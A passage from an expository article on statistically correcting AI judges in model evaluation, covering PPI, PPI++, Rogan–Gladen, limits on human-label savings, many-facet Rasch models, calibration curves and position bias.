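Suppose people label 200 random answers and find 110 of them (55%) good. The judge passes 99 of the 110 good answers and 27 of the 90 bad ones, for a total of 126, or 63%. On 1,000 other answers, it passes 60%. The 3-point gap suggests that the labelled sample is slightly better than the rest, and that 55% is a little too high. Here λ is 0.52, so PPI++ lowers the 55% by about half of the gap.

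| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.600 | ±0.030 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.500 | ±0.105 |
| Labels alone (λ = 0) | 0.550 | ±0.069 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 0.520 | ±0.067 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.52) | 0.534 | ±0.057 |

In a simulation by Angelopoulos and colleagues, PPI++ behaved like PPI when the predictions were accurate and like using the labels alone when the predictions were very noisy. At noise levels in between, it clearly outperformed both.

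The statistics behind both methods are older than AI judges. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) identifies PPI with the "difference estimator" from survey sampling, and PPI++ with the generalised regression estimator from the same field. Survey statisticians use these estimators to combine a small, carefully measured sample with easily collected information about the whole population.

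### Which correction is most precise

Chen and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen with any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ with the best λ has a lower variance than PPI, and no other well-behaved estimator that uses the same data can be more precise in large samples.

In the worked example, Rogan–Gladen loses precision because it uses the 200 labelled answers only to measure the judge's error rates. It ignores that 110 of them were good, which in a random sample is also evidence about the true rate. The variance formulas in the paper imply that PPI++ is equivalent to the best weighted average of the Rogan–Gladen estimate and the labels' own average. Here, the labels' average of 0.55 gets about 70% of the weight and the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 0.50 gets about 30%, which gives the 0.534 in the table.

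The methods' intervals differ most in width when the judge is weak. Chen and colleagues simulated samples of 2,000 outputs, with 1%, 5% or 10% labelled by people. The intervals from PPI++ were typically 35–55% narrower than those from PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. A calibration set of 20 outputs can contain as few as three good ones, and sensitivity estimates based on three outputs were typically off by 0.3.

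The researchers also used newer Chatbot Arena data, in which Claude Opus 4 competed against three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, with values of J between 0.14 and 0.46. For each pair of models, about 40 to 50 comparisons had labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average interval width |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
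| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they covered nearly the whole scale. PPI++ was far better, though 45 human labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. The raw intervals missed the true win rate in every split for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

This ranking holds only if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike PPI and PPI++, it stays unbiased when the calibration set has a different share of good outputs from the set under evaluation, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. Fiedler notes that an overseer can in principle also reuse its calibration set for other models if the judge's error rates are the same on their outputs. PPI++ is the better choice for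 a single system with freshly labelled, randomly chosen outputs.

Even PPI++ can waste information when scores are graded, because it applies the same λ across the whole scale. If a judge's ratings of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to average human scores of 1, 2 and 9, no single multiplier can account for the jump at the top. Chen and colleagues found that all the corrected intervals stayed valid in such cases, but estimating the average human score separately for each rating gave the narrowest ones.

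The advantages of PPI++ are also large-sample results. The original paper describes it as essentially never worse than ignoring the judge, but *No Free Lunch*, a 2026 conference paper, disputes this. With only 15 to 50 labels, the estimate of λ is itself noisy, and according to Arawjo, PPI++ can then do worse than the labels alone. Arawjo's software reduces this noise by pulling λ towards a more stable value, and it reports no corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 labels.

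## How many human labels a corrected judge saves

Every correction described so far needs human labels, and those labels could estimate the true rate on their own. The judge is worth running only if it makes that estimate more precise, which it doesn't always do.

### Four estimates from the same labels

Suppose people label m randomly chosen answers, and the judge marks so many others that its overall pass rate has no sampling error. Half of the answers are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Four estimates of the true rate then have the same form:

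average label + λ × (judge's overall pass rate − its pass rate on the labelled answers).

With labels alone, λ is 0. PPI sets it to 1, and PPI++ uses the value that minimizes the variance. Rogan–Gladen also fits this form, with λ = 1/J, if its calibration set is the same random sample. For this judge, the variance of the estimate is (0.25 − 0.30λ + 0.24λ²)/m.

| Method | λ | Variance | Labels for a 95% margin of ±5 points |
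|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 0.25/m | 384 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 0.42/m | 640 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.19/m | 292 |
| PPI++ | 0.625 | 0.16/m | 240 |

The order depends on how each method treats a gap between the two pass rates, such as the 3-point gap in the earlier PPI++ example. The gap may arise because the labelled sample contains unusually many good answers, which makes the average label too high, or because the judge wrongly accepted more answers than usual in that sample, in which case the average label needs no correction. Rogan–Gladen treats the whole gap as a difference in sample quality and divides it by J, while PPI++ uses the best compromise between the two explanations. With this judge, Rogan–Gladen overcorrects so much that averaging the human labels alone would be more accurate.

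### When Rogan–Gladen beats labels alone

A more accurate judge can reverse that result. Lee and colleagues derived the condition for a large calibration set and unlimited verdicts. With sensitivity v, specificity w and true rate θ, Rogan–Gladen has the lower variance when

θ(1 − θ)J² ≥ (1 − θ)w(1 − w) + θv(1 − v).

If the two error rates are equal and half of the outputs are good, the judge must be right at least 85.4% of the time. The requirement rises as the share of good outputs moves away from half. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of output meets this requirement only when between 17% and 83% of outputs are good. If just 2% of outputs are bad, as in many safety evaluations, the judge must be right more than 98% of the time.

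Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, three versions of GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Flash. None met the condition at any true rate, though they note that the stronger judges came closer. They treated users' votes as the truth, so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably noise in the votes. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where the judges agreed with people more often, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

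These results assume that an overseer labels a fresh sample for each model. Rogan–Gladen becomes more attractive if one calibration set serves many models. Suppose the overseer has m labels in total and K models to evaluate, each with half of its outputs good. If the overseer divides the labels equally, each model's estimate has a variance of 0.25K/m with labels alone and 0.16K/m with PPI++. If the overseer instead uses all the labels to calibrate the judge once, each model's Rogan–Gladen estimate has a variance of 0.42/m, which is lower than with labels alone when there are at least two models, and lower than with PPI++ when there are at least three.

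PPI can't reuse labels in this way because it is biased when the share of good outputs in the calibration set differs from the share in the outputs being evaluated. Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets in which 25% to 75% of outputs were good, while the model under evaluation was right 50% of the time. If 75% of the calibration outputs were good, PPI would estimate the model's accuracy at 60%.

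An estimate of the judge's bias on one model can't be reused for another if the judge's error rates differ between them, so Dorner and colleagues argue that an overseer has to estimate the bias separately for each model.

### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues asked how many labels any correction could save under those conditions. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, PPI++ reduces the variance of the labels' average by a factor of 1 − ρ², so each label does the work of

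1/(1 − ρ²)

labels. In the example above, ρ² is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6. The paper proves that no unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no verdicts if it uses only the verdicts and labels, without modelling how they depend on the content of each case. More verdicts don't help beyond this point. They pin down the judge's pass rate, but only labels show how the pass rate relates to the truth. Halving the number of labels takes a correlation of 0.71, and cutting it by 90% takes 0.95.

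The correlation is hard to raise when the model being evaluated is as accurate as the judge. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge makes 10 mistakes marking its answers. A judge that accepted every answer would also make 10 mistakes. The most useful judge that makes 10 mistakes rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Its ρ² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8. If the model gets 99 questions right and the judge makes one mistake, the factor is 1.98.

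Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor never exceeds two if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. They write ρ² in terms of the model's accuracy and the judge's accuracy and specificity, then check every point where ρ² could be largest. For such a judge, the maximum approaches one half as both accuracies approach 100%.

Lee and colleagues' condition for Rogan–Gladen to be worthwhile is equivalent to ρ² ≥ 0.5. Because of the limit above, Rogan–Gladen can't beat labels alone when the judge is no more accurate than the model, unless the overseer reuses the calibration set.

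The saving can be much smaller if the judge and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose both answer two-option questions, and the model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. The judge then shares all of the model's mistakes, so it accepts every wrong answer the model gives. In this case, the corrected judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.125.

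The paper tested these predictions on real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judges answered the questions themselves, and their answers replaced the answer key. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B each judged several models. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when a strong judge graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 was the judge and experts' preferences were taken as the truth. There the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

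These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age. It requires a fair comparison between the judge's accuracy and the model's, which is harder to make for win rates. A model that wins half of its comparisons scores 50%, and any useful judge is right more often than that. In that case the theorem sets no limit on the savings, and a judge with equal error rates on wins and losses halves the number of human labels needed at 85.4% accuracy.

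### An unbiased judge that saves nothing

The formula for the saving includes the judge's correlation with the truth but not its bias. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge's pass rate matches the model's accuracy, and its verdicts agree with the truth 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But J and ρ are zero, so the judge saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge can agree with the truth at any rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

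The overseer doesn't know that this judge is unbiased, and estimating its bias is as hard as estimating the model's accuracy directly.

A constant bias doesn't affect the saving with graded scores, either. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors of the earlier judges A and B are unrelated to it, judge A, which scores 0.10 too high with little noise, has a ρ² of 0.94. Each human label combined with A's scores then gives as much precision as 17 labels alone. For B, which is unbiased but noisy, ρ² is 0.31 and each label is equivalent to 1.4.

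For a yes-or-no judge that is better than chance, ρ² can't exceed Youden's J, so J gives a quick upper limit on the savings. Fiedler measured J values from 0.09 to 0.67, which means the factor is at most 1.1 for the judge with the lowest J and 3.0 for the one with the highest. Real savings are probably lower, since the factors in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were much closer to their lower bound, which depends on J².

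### Ways around the limit

The most promising exception is a task where judging an answer is easier than producing one. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. Saving 90% of the labels then requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. A specialised judge with plenty of training data might achieve this, as might a strong general model grading a weaker one.

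Judging AI safety research doesn't yet seem to be such a task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of 92 pairs of research proposals, where the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only labels in which they reported strong confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time.

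If Fable 5's errors are symmetric and the first and second proposals are equally likely to be the better one, 60% accuracy implies a J of 0.2 and a ρ² of 0.04. Each human label is then as informative as 1.04 labels without the judge, which saves about 4% of the labels. Rogan–Gladen would need 24 times as many labels as a plain average of the labels. The 60% estimate comes from only 92 pairs, so it is uncertain by about 10 points either way, but even 70% accuracy would make each label equivalent to only 1.19 labels. A second human with 77% accuracy would make it equivalent to 1.41.

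A corrected judge saves somewhat more human labels when its verdicts are graded. Dorner and colleagues used the probability that their judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to each answer instead of its single choice, and the saving grew for every model they tested. It was still less than a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only slightly more than two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5 points less accurate than the judge.

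An overseer can also divide the test into groups and correct the judge separately in each, since a judge that is weaker overall than the model it judges may be stronger on some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, most subjects had a larger factor than the test as a whole, but none had a factor above two. When the two stronger models judged GPT-4, six subjects had a factor above two with one judge, and one subject did with the other.

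### Small calibration sets

In practice the number of verdicts is limited too. Arawjo recommends estimating the benefit in advance with the formula

effective labels = m/[1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)],

where N is the total number of cases the judge has marked, including the m labelled ones. With 200 labels, 1,000 further verdicts and a ρ² of 0.375, the result is 291. The thousand verdicts are worth 91 labels.

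In Arawjo's small-sample simulations, using PPI++ at a ρ² of 0.4 was equivalent to having 1.57 times as many human labels on average, and 1.36 times as many in the worst setting. At 0.6 the figure was about 2.3 times, but at 0.2 the gain in the worst setting was only 6%. Arawjo therefore advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. When the model being evaluated is at least as accurate as its judge, the factor-two limit caps ρ² at 0.5, so only values from 0.4 to 0.5 meet that target.

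The same paper recommends at least 30 labels for each system or condition, twice the minimum that its software accepts. These thresholds suit reasonably common outcomes. If 5% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing no bad outputs, and the overseer then learns nothing about the judge's specificity.

A small labelled set can also make a judge look perfect. If the judge agrees with all 30 labels, PPI treats it as having no errors, although a judge that is wrong 9% of the time would match all 30 about 6% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one false acceptance and one false rejection, and disclosing them. This keeps the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval.

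The labels must also be separate from any that the overseer used to improve the judge. If the overseer adjusts the judge's prompt after reading where it disagreed with the human labels, the judge will look more accurate on those cases than it is on new ones.

### Bounds on the judge's error rates

Savings are limited because the overseer has to learn the judge's error rates from the same labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that if the overseer knew these rates exactly, each additional verdict would be worth ρ² of a label, with no limit on the total. In the example with 200 labels and 1,000 further verdicts, the total would be 200 + 0.375 × 1,000 = 575 effective labels, instead of 291.

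Nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly, and a wrong value causes a bias that more verdicts can't remove. If the true specificity is 0.70 but the overseer assumes 0.72, a 60% pass rate from the judge gives a corrected estimate of 51.6% when the true rate is 50%. When failures are rare, the error rate that matters most is the share of good outputs that the judge wrongly rejects. If 2% of outputs are bad and J is 0.8, a one-point error in that share shifts the estimated failure rate by about 1.2 points, more than half of the true rate.

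Shen and colleagues' method uses the labelled cases to calculate a 75% interval, rather than an exact value, for each of the judge's two error rates. It then finds the failure rate and error rates that make all the observed labels and verdicts most likely, considering only error rates inside those intervals. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The proof of the factor-two limit covers only unbiased methods, so it doesn't apply here.

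The method improved modestly on PPI++ and similar methods. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower on toxic comments and on potentially unsafe chatbot answers, which is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that also grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to 23% on the comments and just over 30% on the chatbot answers. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

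The intervals and the estimate are computed from the same labels, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this reuse. Their theory for fixed values also suggests that the advantage can reverse in large samples, where the variance is small but any bias from wrong values remains.

### Certifying a failure rate below a limit

Sometimes an overseer needs to know only whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, for example before a release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this that passes a model at or above the limit at most about 5% of the time. The test estimates how many outputs the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for sampling error and for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The model passes if the judge flags fewer outputs than the resulting number.

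Whether the judge helps again depends on its accuracy. For a model near the limit, the test beats one using labels alone under the same condition that Lee and colleagues found, and the condition becomes stricter for safer models. In simulations with 100 labels, 10,000 verdicts and a limit of 25%, the test beat labels alone only with good judges. Tests based on PPI usually certified more of the acceptable models, but Feng and colleagues preferred to estimate error rates explicitly because knowing those rates helps an overseer choose a judge. No practical method matched a test with exactly known error rates, and Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

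Stricter limits are much harder to certify with a judge. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge flags 90% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. It would flag 14% of the outputs of a model that fails exactly 5% of the time. If the overseer measured the judge's error rates on 95 good and 5 bad outputs, the safety margin would be about 5 points even with 10,000 verdicts. A model would then pass only if the judge flagged less than 9% of its outputs. Even a model that never fails would not pass, because the judge would flag 10% of its outputs. With 100 labels and no judge, the overseer could certify any model with at most one failure in the sample, and a model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 74% of the time.

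## Correcting individual scores and decision thresholds

Correcting an average doesn't change the individual verdicts behind it. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 marks 1,000 answers, half of them good. It passes 600, and the Rogan–Gladen correction reduces the estimated number of good answers to 500. But the 600 passes include 150 bad answers and the 400 rejections include 50 good ones, and the correction doesn't identify any of them. The corrected figure is enough for an overseer who only wants a failure rate, but a monitoring system that has to block each answer or let it through still makes the same 200 mistakes.

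A pass or fail verdict gives the overseer little information for correcting individual judgments. In this example, the overseer can only conclude that each passed answer has a 75% chance of being good. Graded scores can sometimes be corrected individually.

### Moving the pass mark

Suppose a chatbot's answer must deserve at least 7 out of 10 before it goes to the user. If a judge always scores answers 2 points too high, the overseer can raise the pass mark to 9. An answer that deserves a 7 then gets a 9 and passes, while one that deserves a 6 gets an 8 and fails, so every pass-or-fail decision is correct.

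Now take a judge with no bias whose errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2 points. An answer that deserves 6 passes whenever the error is +1 or more, which happens 31% of the time. Moving the pass mark only trades one kind of mistake for the other:

| Pass mark | An answer worth 6 passes | An answer worth 8 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31% | 31% |
| 8 | 16% | 50% |
| 9 | 7% | 69% |
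| 10 | 2% | 84% |

An overseer who considers accepting a bad answer much worse than rejecting a good one may still prefer the higher threshold, but changing the threshold doesn't make the judge better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

Changing the pass mark can work even when the bias varies with the quality of the answer. Let f(q) be the score that the judge gives to an answer of quality q. If f is strictly increasing, an answer deserves at least 7 exactly when its score is at least f(7), so f(7) is the right pass mark. For example, a judge that gives every answer a score of 4 + q/2 overrates answers of quality below 8 and underrates those above 8, but a pass mark of 7.5 still passes exactly the answers that deserve at least 7.

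The map f must also be stable, meaning the same for every case the overseer applies it to. If the judge adds 2 points to long answers and nothing to short ones, a pass mark of 9 rejects short answers worth 7 or 8, and a pass mark of 7 accepts long answers worth 5 or 6.

A ceiling breaks the other half of the condition. If the scale ends at 10, the judge that scores 2 points too high gives a 10 to answers worth 8, 9 and 10. The overseer can still enforce a minimum of 7, but not a minimum of 9. No correction that uses only the score can separate the three answers, because they all have the same score. Other information might separate them, such as the probability-weighted average that Wang and colleagues used to break ties, if the judge gave one 10 a higher probability than another.

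This problem is milder when a judge gives items of different quality similar scores rather than identical ones. Suppose a judge compresses quality from 0 to 10 into scores from 6 to 8, with random errors of only 0.3 points. Undoing the compression multiplies differences by five, so the errors grow to 1.5 points. A judge can therefore look precise merely because its scores hardly vary. The precision of a single corrected score depends on the noise divided by the slope of f, just as the Rogan–Gladen correction divides the noise by J.

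### The many-facet Rasch model

Examination boards have the same problem with human examiners, since a candidate may fail only because the work went to a strict one. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, describe a model that separates the examiner's strictness from the quality of the work. It extends an earlier model by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, and "facets" are the factors that influence a grade. The model is

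log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade just below. B is the quality of the work, D is the difficulty of the item (a task or a marking criterion), and C is the severity of the judge. Fₖ is the category threshold, or how hard it is to get from grade k − 1 to grade k. B, D, C and Fₖ are all in logits, the units of log-odds.

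On a pass-or-fail item with D and F at zero, work with a quality of 1 passes with probability 0.73 before a judge of severity 0 and 0.50 before a judge of severity 1. For excellent work with a quality of 4, the same difference in severity lowers the probability only from 0.98 to 0.95. The model thus accounts for the smaller effect of severity near the ends of the scale, where subtracting a fixed number of points would overcorrect.

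Software finds the values that best fit all the grades at once, but only if the judges' work overlaps. If one judge marks every answer to one question and another marks every answer to a different question, a low average could come from a hard question or a strict judge. Linacre and colleagues studied an exam on preparing tissue slides, in which 15 judges rotated among the items and three judges marked parts of each candidate's work. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 and another scored 33, but after the adjustment for severity their measures were 0.43 and 0.41 logits. With a pass mark of 30 on the raw scores, the first candidate would have failed and the second would have passed, although they were practically equal.

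Training the judges to agree doesn't remove such differences. Lunz, Wright and Linacre (1990), in *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores*, analysed a similar examination with 18 judges, who had spent three hours discussing the standards beforehand. Their severities still ranged from −1.19 to 1.08 logits. Two candidates with the same raw score of 64 out of 75 differed by 0.82 logits after correction, entirely because of who had marked them. Lunz and colleagues recommend correcting the scores instead of retraining the judges. They accept that judges differ in severity but require them to be "consistent within those levels".

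An old answer to the choice between biased and noisy judges favours the consistent judge with a known bias. In *Rating, Judges and Fairness* (1998), Linacre argues against forced agreement and writes that "each judge is expected to rate independently of the other judges". The model can then measure the systematic part of their disagreement and adjust for it. Boards that call in a third judge whenever two differ by more than a point encourage both to avoid the extreme grades. Agreement rises, but the grades contain less information, and two lenient judges who agree are still lenient. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* adds that two perfectly reliable judges would always give identical grades and so "would act as one judge".

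The advice assumes that severity and consistency are separate traits, and some evidence supports this. Measurement Research Associates, a testing company, found only low and non-significant correlations between examiners' severity and consistency.

An AI judge is consistent in the sense needed here if its grades across many different cases stay close to what its severity predicts. Returning the same score on a rerun isn't enough, since Tiwari's two judges usually did that while misjudging some answers upwards and others downwards. Lunz and colleagues checked consistency with a fit statistic, the average squared gap between actual and predicted grades relative to the gap that the model expects. Values near 1 are normal, and high values indicate an erratic judge. Very low values can also be a warning, as the judge with the lowest value had used only two of the four grades for staining.

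Near-identical judges are also a problem for the model. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, a page from the manual for Linacre's own software, distinguishes "independent experts" from "rating machines" and suggests leaving the judges out of the model when they agree on more than 90% of grades. Several copies of one AI model would probably reach that level of agreement on easy cases.

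### AI judges as raters

Linking the judges is easy with AI, since every judge can mark every case. Sunkavalli did this with 12 judges of Brazilian essays, in over 100,000 scoring events, and found that they differed most in severity. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1000. On English essays the spread was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%. The 12 judges had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56, which would not have revealed these differences because correlation ignores a constant shift in scores.

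Severity accounted for 16.7% of the total variance. Adjusting for it would remove about 43% of the variance that comes from the judges. The other 57%, which comes from reruns and disagreements over particular essays, would stay in the individual scores.

The adjustment is also relative, because the model sets the panel's average severity to zero. If all 12 judges are too strict, they stay too strict. Correcting a shared bias takes human ratings, like those used in *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), a study of hate speech. More than 11,000 people had rated social media comments on ten items, from disrespect to calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily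 than the median person.

One severity per judge was not enough to describe these differences. The researchers added a term for each model-item pair, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. Relative to what its overall severity predicted, every model applied the general label "hate speech" more readily, but the models were generally less likely to identify dehumanisation, violence or genocide in a comment. A second set of terms, for the group that a comment attacked, was significant in 82 of 126 cases. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. Shifting every score by the same amount would not correct these errors and would make some of them larger.

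When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, severity rose significantly for the four least capable models. The odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring grades fell by almost half. On three items the category thresholds were also out of order, so a higher grade did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment. For one of these, violence, the models still agreed well with one another. People wrote the comments, and hate speech is an unusually contested subject, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to judging a chatbot's answers, but anyone using an AI judge for that still needs to check for them.

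In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) examined the errors that remain after the model is fitted. They fitted it separately to the ratings of eight people and to those of 17 small open-weight AI judges, who had all rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37. The remaining errors, measured as the differences between the ratings of each summary on each criterion and the model's predictions, had a correlation of only 0.15. With just the three experts and the seven larger judges, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but for the remaining errors it was 0.09.

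So the cases that are hard for AI judges are mostly not the ones that are hard for people. Noise probably explains part of the low figure, since an average over three experts is erratic. But the difference also clearly depended on what was being judged. The AI judges had most trouble with whether a summary was faithful to its source, where 75% of cases counted as hard for them and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Simple features of the text, such as length and the number of digits, partly predicted which cases people found easy and AI judges found hard. An overseer could send those cases to a person, which would help more than adjusting the scores further.

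These findings fit the model's known assumptions. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the standard version assumes all raters are equally consistent and each rater is equally severe towards every subject. Their extension drops both assumptions, but they tested it only on human raters. More flexible models also need more ratings. With nine judges and 14 target groups, Sachdeva and Boudol already had to estimate 126 corrections instead of nine.

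### Calibration curves

An overseer who has a single judge and a calibration set can use a simpler tool, a calibration curve, which gives the average human score for each score from the judge. If people give an average of 7 to the answers that the judge scores 9, the curve replaces each 9 with a 7.

Calibration changes a noisy judge's scores even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose that answers deserve 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that an unbiased judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 2. A high score is partly good luck, so the best estimate of an answer's quality is halfway between 6 and its score. An 8 becomes a 7, and a 10 becomes an 8. The calibrated score is right on average, but an answer with a raw score of 10 still has a 24% chance of deserving less than 7. For a judge that always scores 2 points too high, the curve subtracts 2 and leaves no error.

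*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* compared a straight line with a flexible curve from a small neural network. The biased judge in this test was simulated. The author, Andrea Morandi of Cisco, took GPT-4's scores for 1,700 answers as the truth and computed the judge's scores from them with a formula. The formula made the judge strict, squeezed its scores together, gave some wordy answers a bonus and added noise. Morandi set aside 200 of the 1,700 answers for testing. The results on those 200, on a scale of 1 to 5, were:

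| Correction | Labelled answers | Average error | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 |

Each method halved the error with 100 labels, mostly by removing a constant shift of 0.71 points. Another 1,400 labels did not improve the straight line and reduced the neural network's error by 0.02. The network's advantage is expected because the formula included a bend that no straight line can fit. The network's results also come from one random draw, and when Morandi repeated the straight-line test 50 times, the error varied by about 0.023 between draws. The experiment shows how the methods behave when the bias has a known shape, but not how real judges err.

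The straight line can't change the correlation because it only shifts and stretches the scores. The neural network applies a curve to them, but it also keeps the answers in essentially the same order. For a pass-or-fail decision, applying any increasing curve is therefore equivalent to moving the pass mark on the raw scores. Calibration finds the right pass mark but doesn't make the judge better at sorting good answers from bad ones.

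Morandi suggests that if the slope of the line may well be below 0.3, the overseer should fix the judge's instructions instead of correcting its scores. When human and judge scores are equally spread out, the slope equals their correlation, so at a slope of 0.3 the judge's scores explain only 9% of the variance in the human scores. When the spreads differ, the same slope can correspond to a quite different correlation, so the correlation is the safer guide.

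*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) corrects the judge's scores with a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. The method, isotonic regression, sorts the labelled answers by the judge's score and averages the labels at each score. Wherever the average drops as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups. If answers scored 5, 6, 7 and 8 have average labels of 4, 6, 5 and 8, and the groups are equally large, the curve becomes 4, 5.5, 5.5 and 8. The overall average stays the same, but the curve no longer separates a 6 from a 7, because the labels did not support ranking a 7 above a 6.

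A two-stage version also uses other features of the answer, such as its length. It can change the ranking of the answers, so it can improve individual decisions in ways that no curve based on the score alone can.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with answers from five systems. Intervals computed from the raw scores missed the true average in all 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. With labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of systems correctly. The labels came from GPT-5, so the test would not have revealed any bias that GPT-5 shared with the judge.

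To check whether the curve is stable, the overseer labels a small sample from each new system and tests whether the labels differ on average from the curve's predictions. Three systems passed. The fourth, which the researchers had designed to be unhelpful, failed because its labels were 0.31 lower on average than the curve predicted. When a system fails, the overseer has to fit a new curve or stop reporting that system's absolute score. Because the check only compares averages, a curve that overrates half of a system's answers and underrates the other half by the same amount would still pass.

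### Error in the human labels

All these corrections bring the judge's scores closer to those of the people who wrote the labels, who have their own tendencies to score harshly or leniently. Suppose the person labelling the calibration set is 1 point too lenient. The judge that scores 2 points too high then appears to score only 1 point too high, so the overseer sets the pass mark at 8 instead of 9, and every answer worth 6 passes.

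Trained raters can differ by more than that. In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes analysed essays from a German language test that pairs of specialists had graded on four levels. The pairs agreed exactly on between 10% and 70% of their essays. One pair agreed on only 5 of 21 essays, and the same rater gave the higher grade on the other 16, yet their grades had a correlation of 0.66. Eckes also warns that agreement doesn't show accuracy, since two equally lenient raters will agree.

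Random errors in graded labels do less harm because they average out along the calibration curve, so the overseer only needs more labels. But when labels are yes-or-no, even random errors distort the correction, because they make the judge's sensitivity and specificity look lower than they are.

An overseer can reduce the bias by having several people label overlapping cases, fitting the Rasch model to their labels, and calibrating the judge to the adjusted scores. Sachdeva and Boudol's human scale separates each annotator's severity from each comment's score in this way. But the model measures annotators' severity relative to the group, as it does for AI judges, so any leniency that all the annotators share remains in the scale. To find it, an overseer needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's rating, such as the result of running a program that both the judge and the annotators marked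 as correct.

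## Cancelling position bias

Position bias is a judge's preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. An overseer can measure it without human labels by having the judge compare the same two answers in both orders. Swapping the answers can't change which one is better, so a judge that changes its verdict was wrong at least once. Because the overseer controls the order, it can also arrange the comparisons so that the bias cancels.

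Position bias is easier to isolate than most other biases. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone can reveal a constant preference for one slot but not a preference for longer answers, because the same answer can be shown in either slot while its length stays fixed.

### Three ways to order the answers

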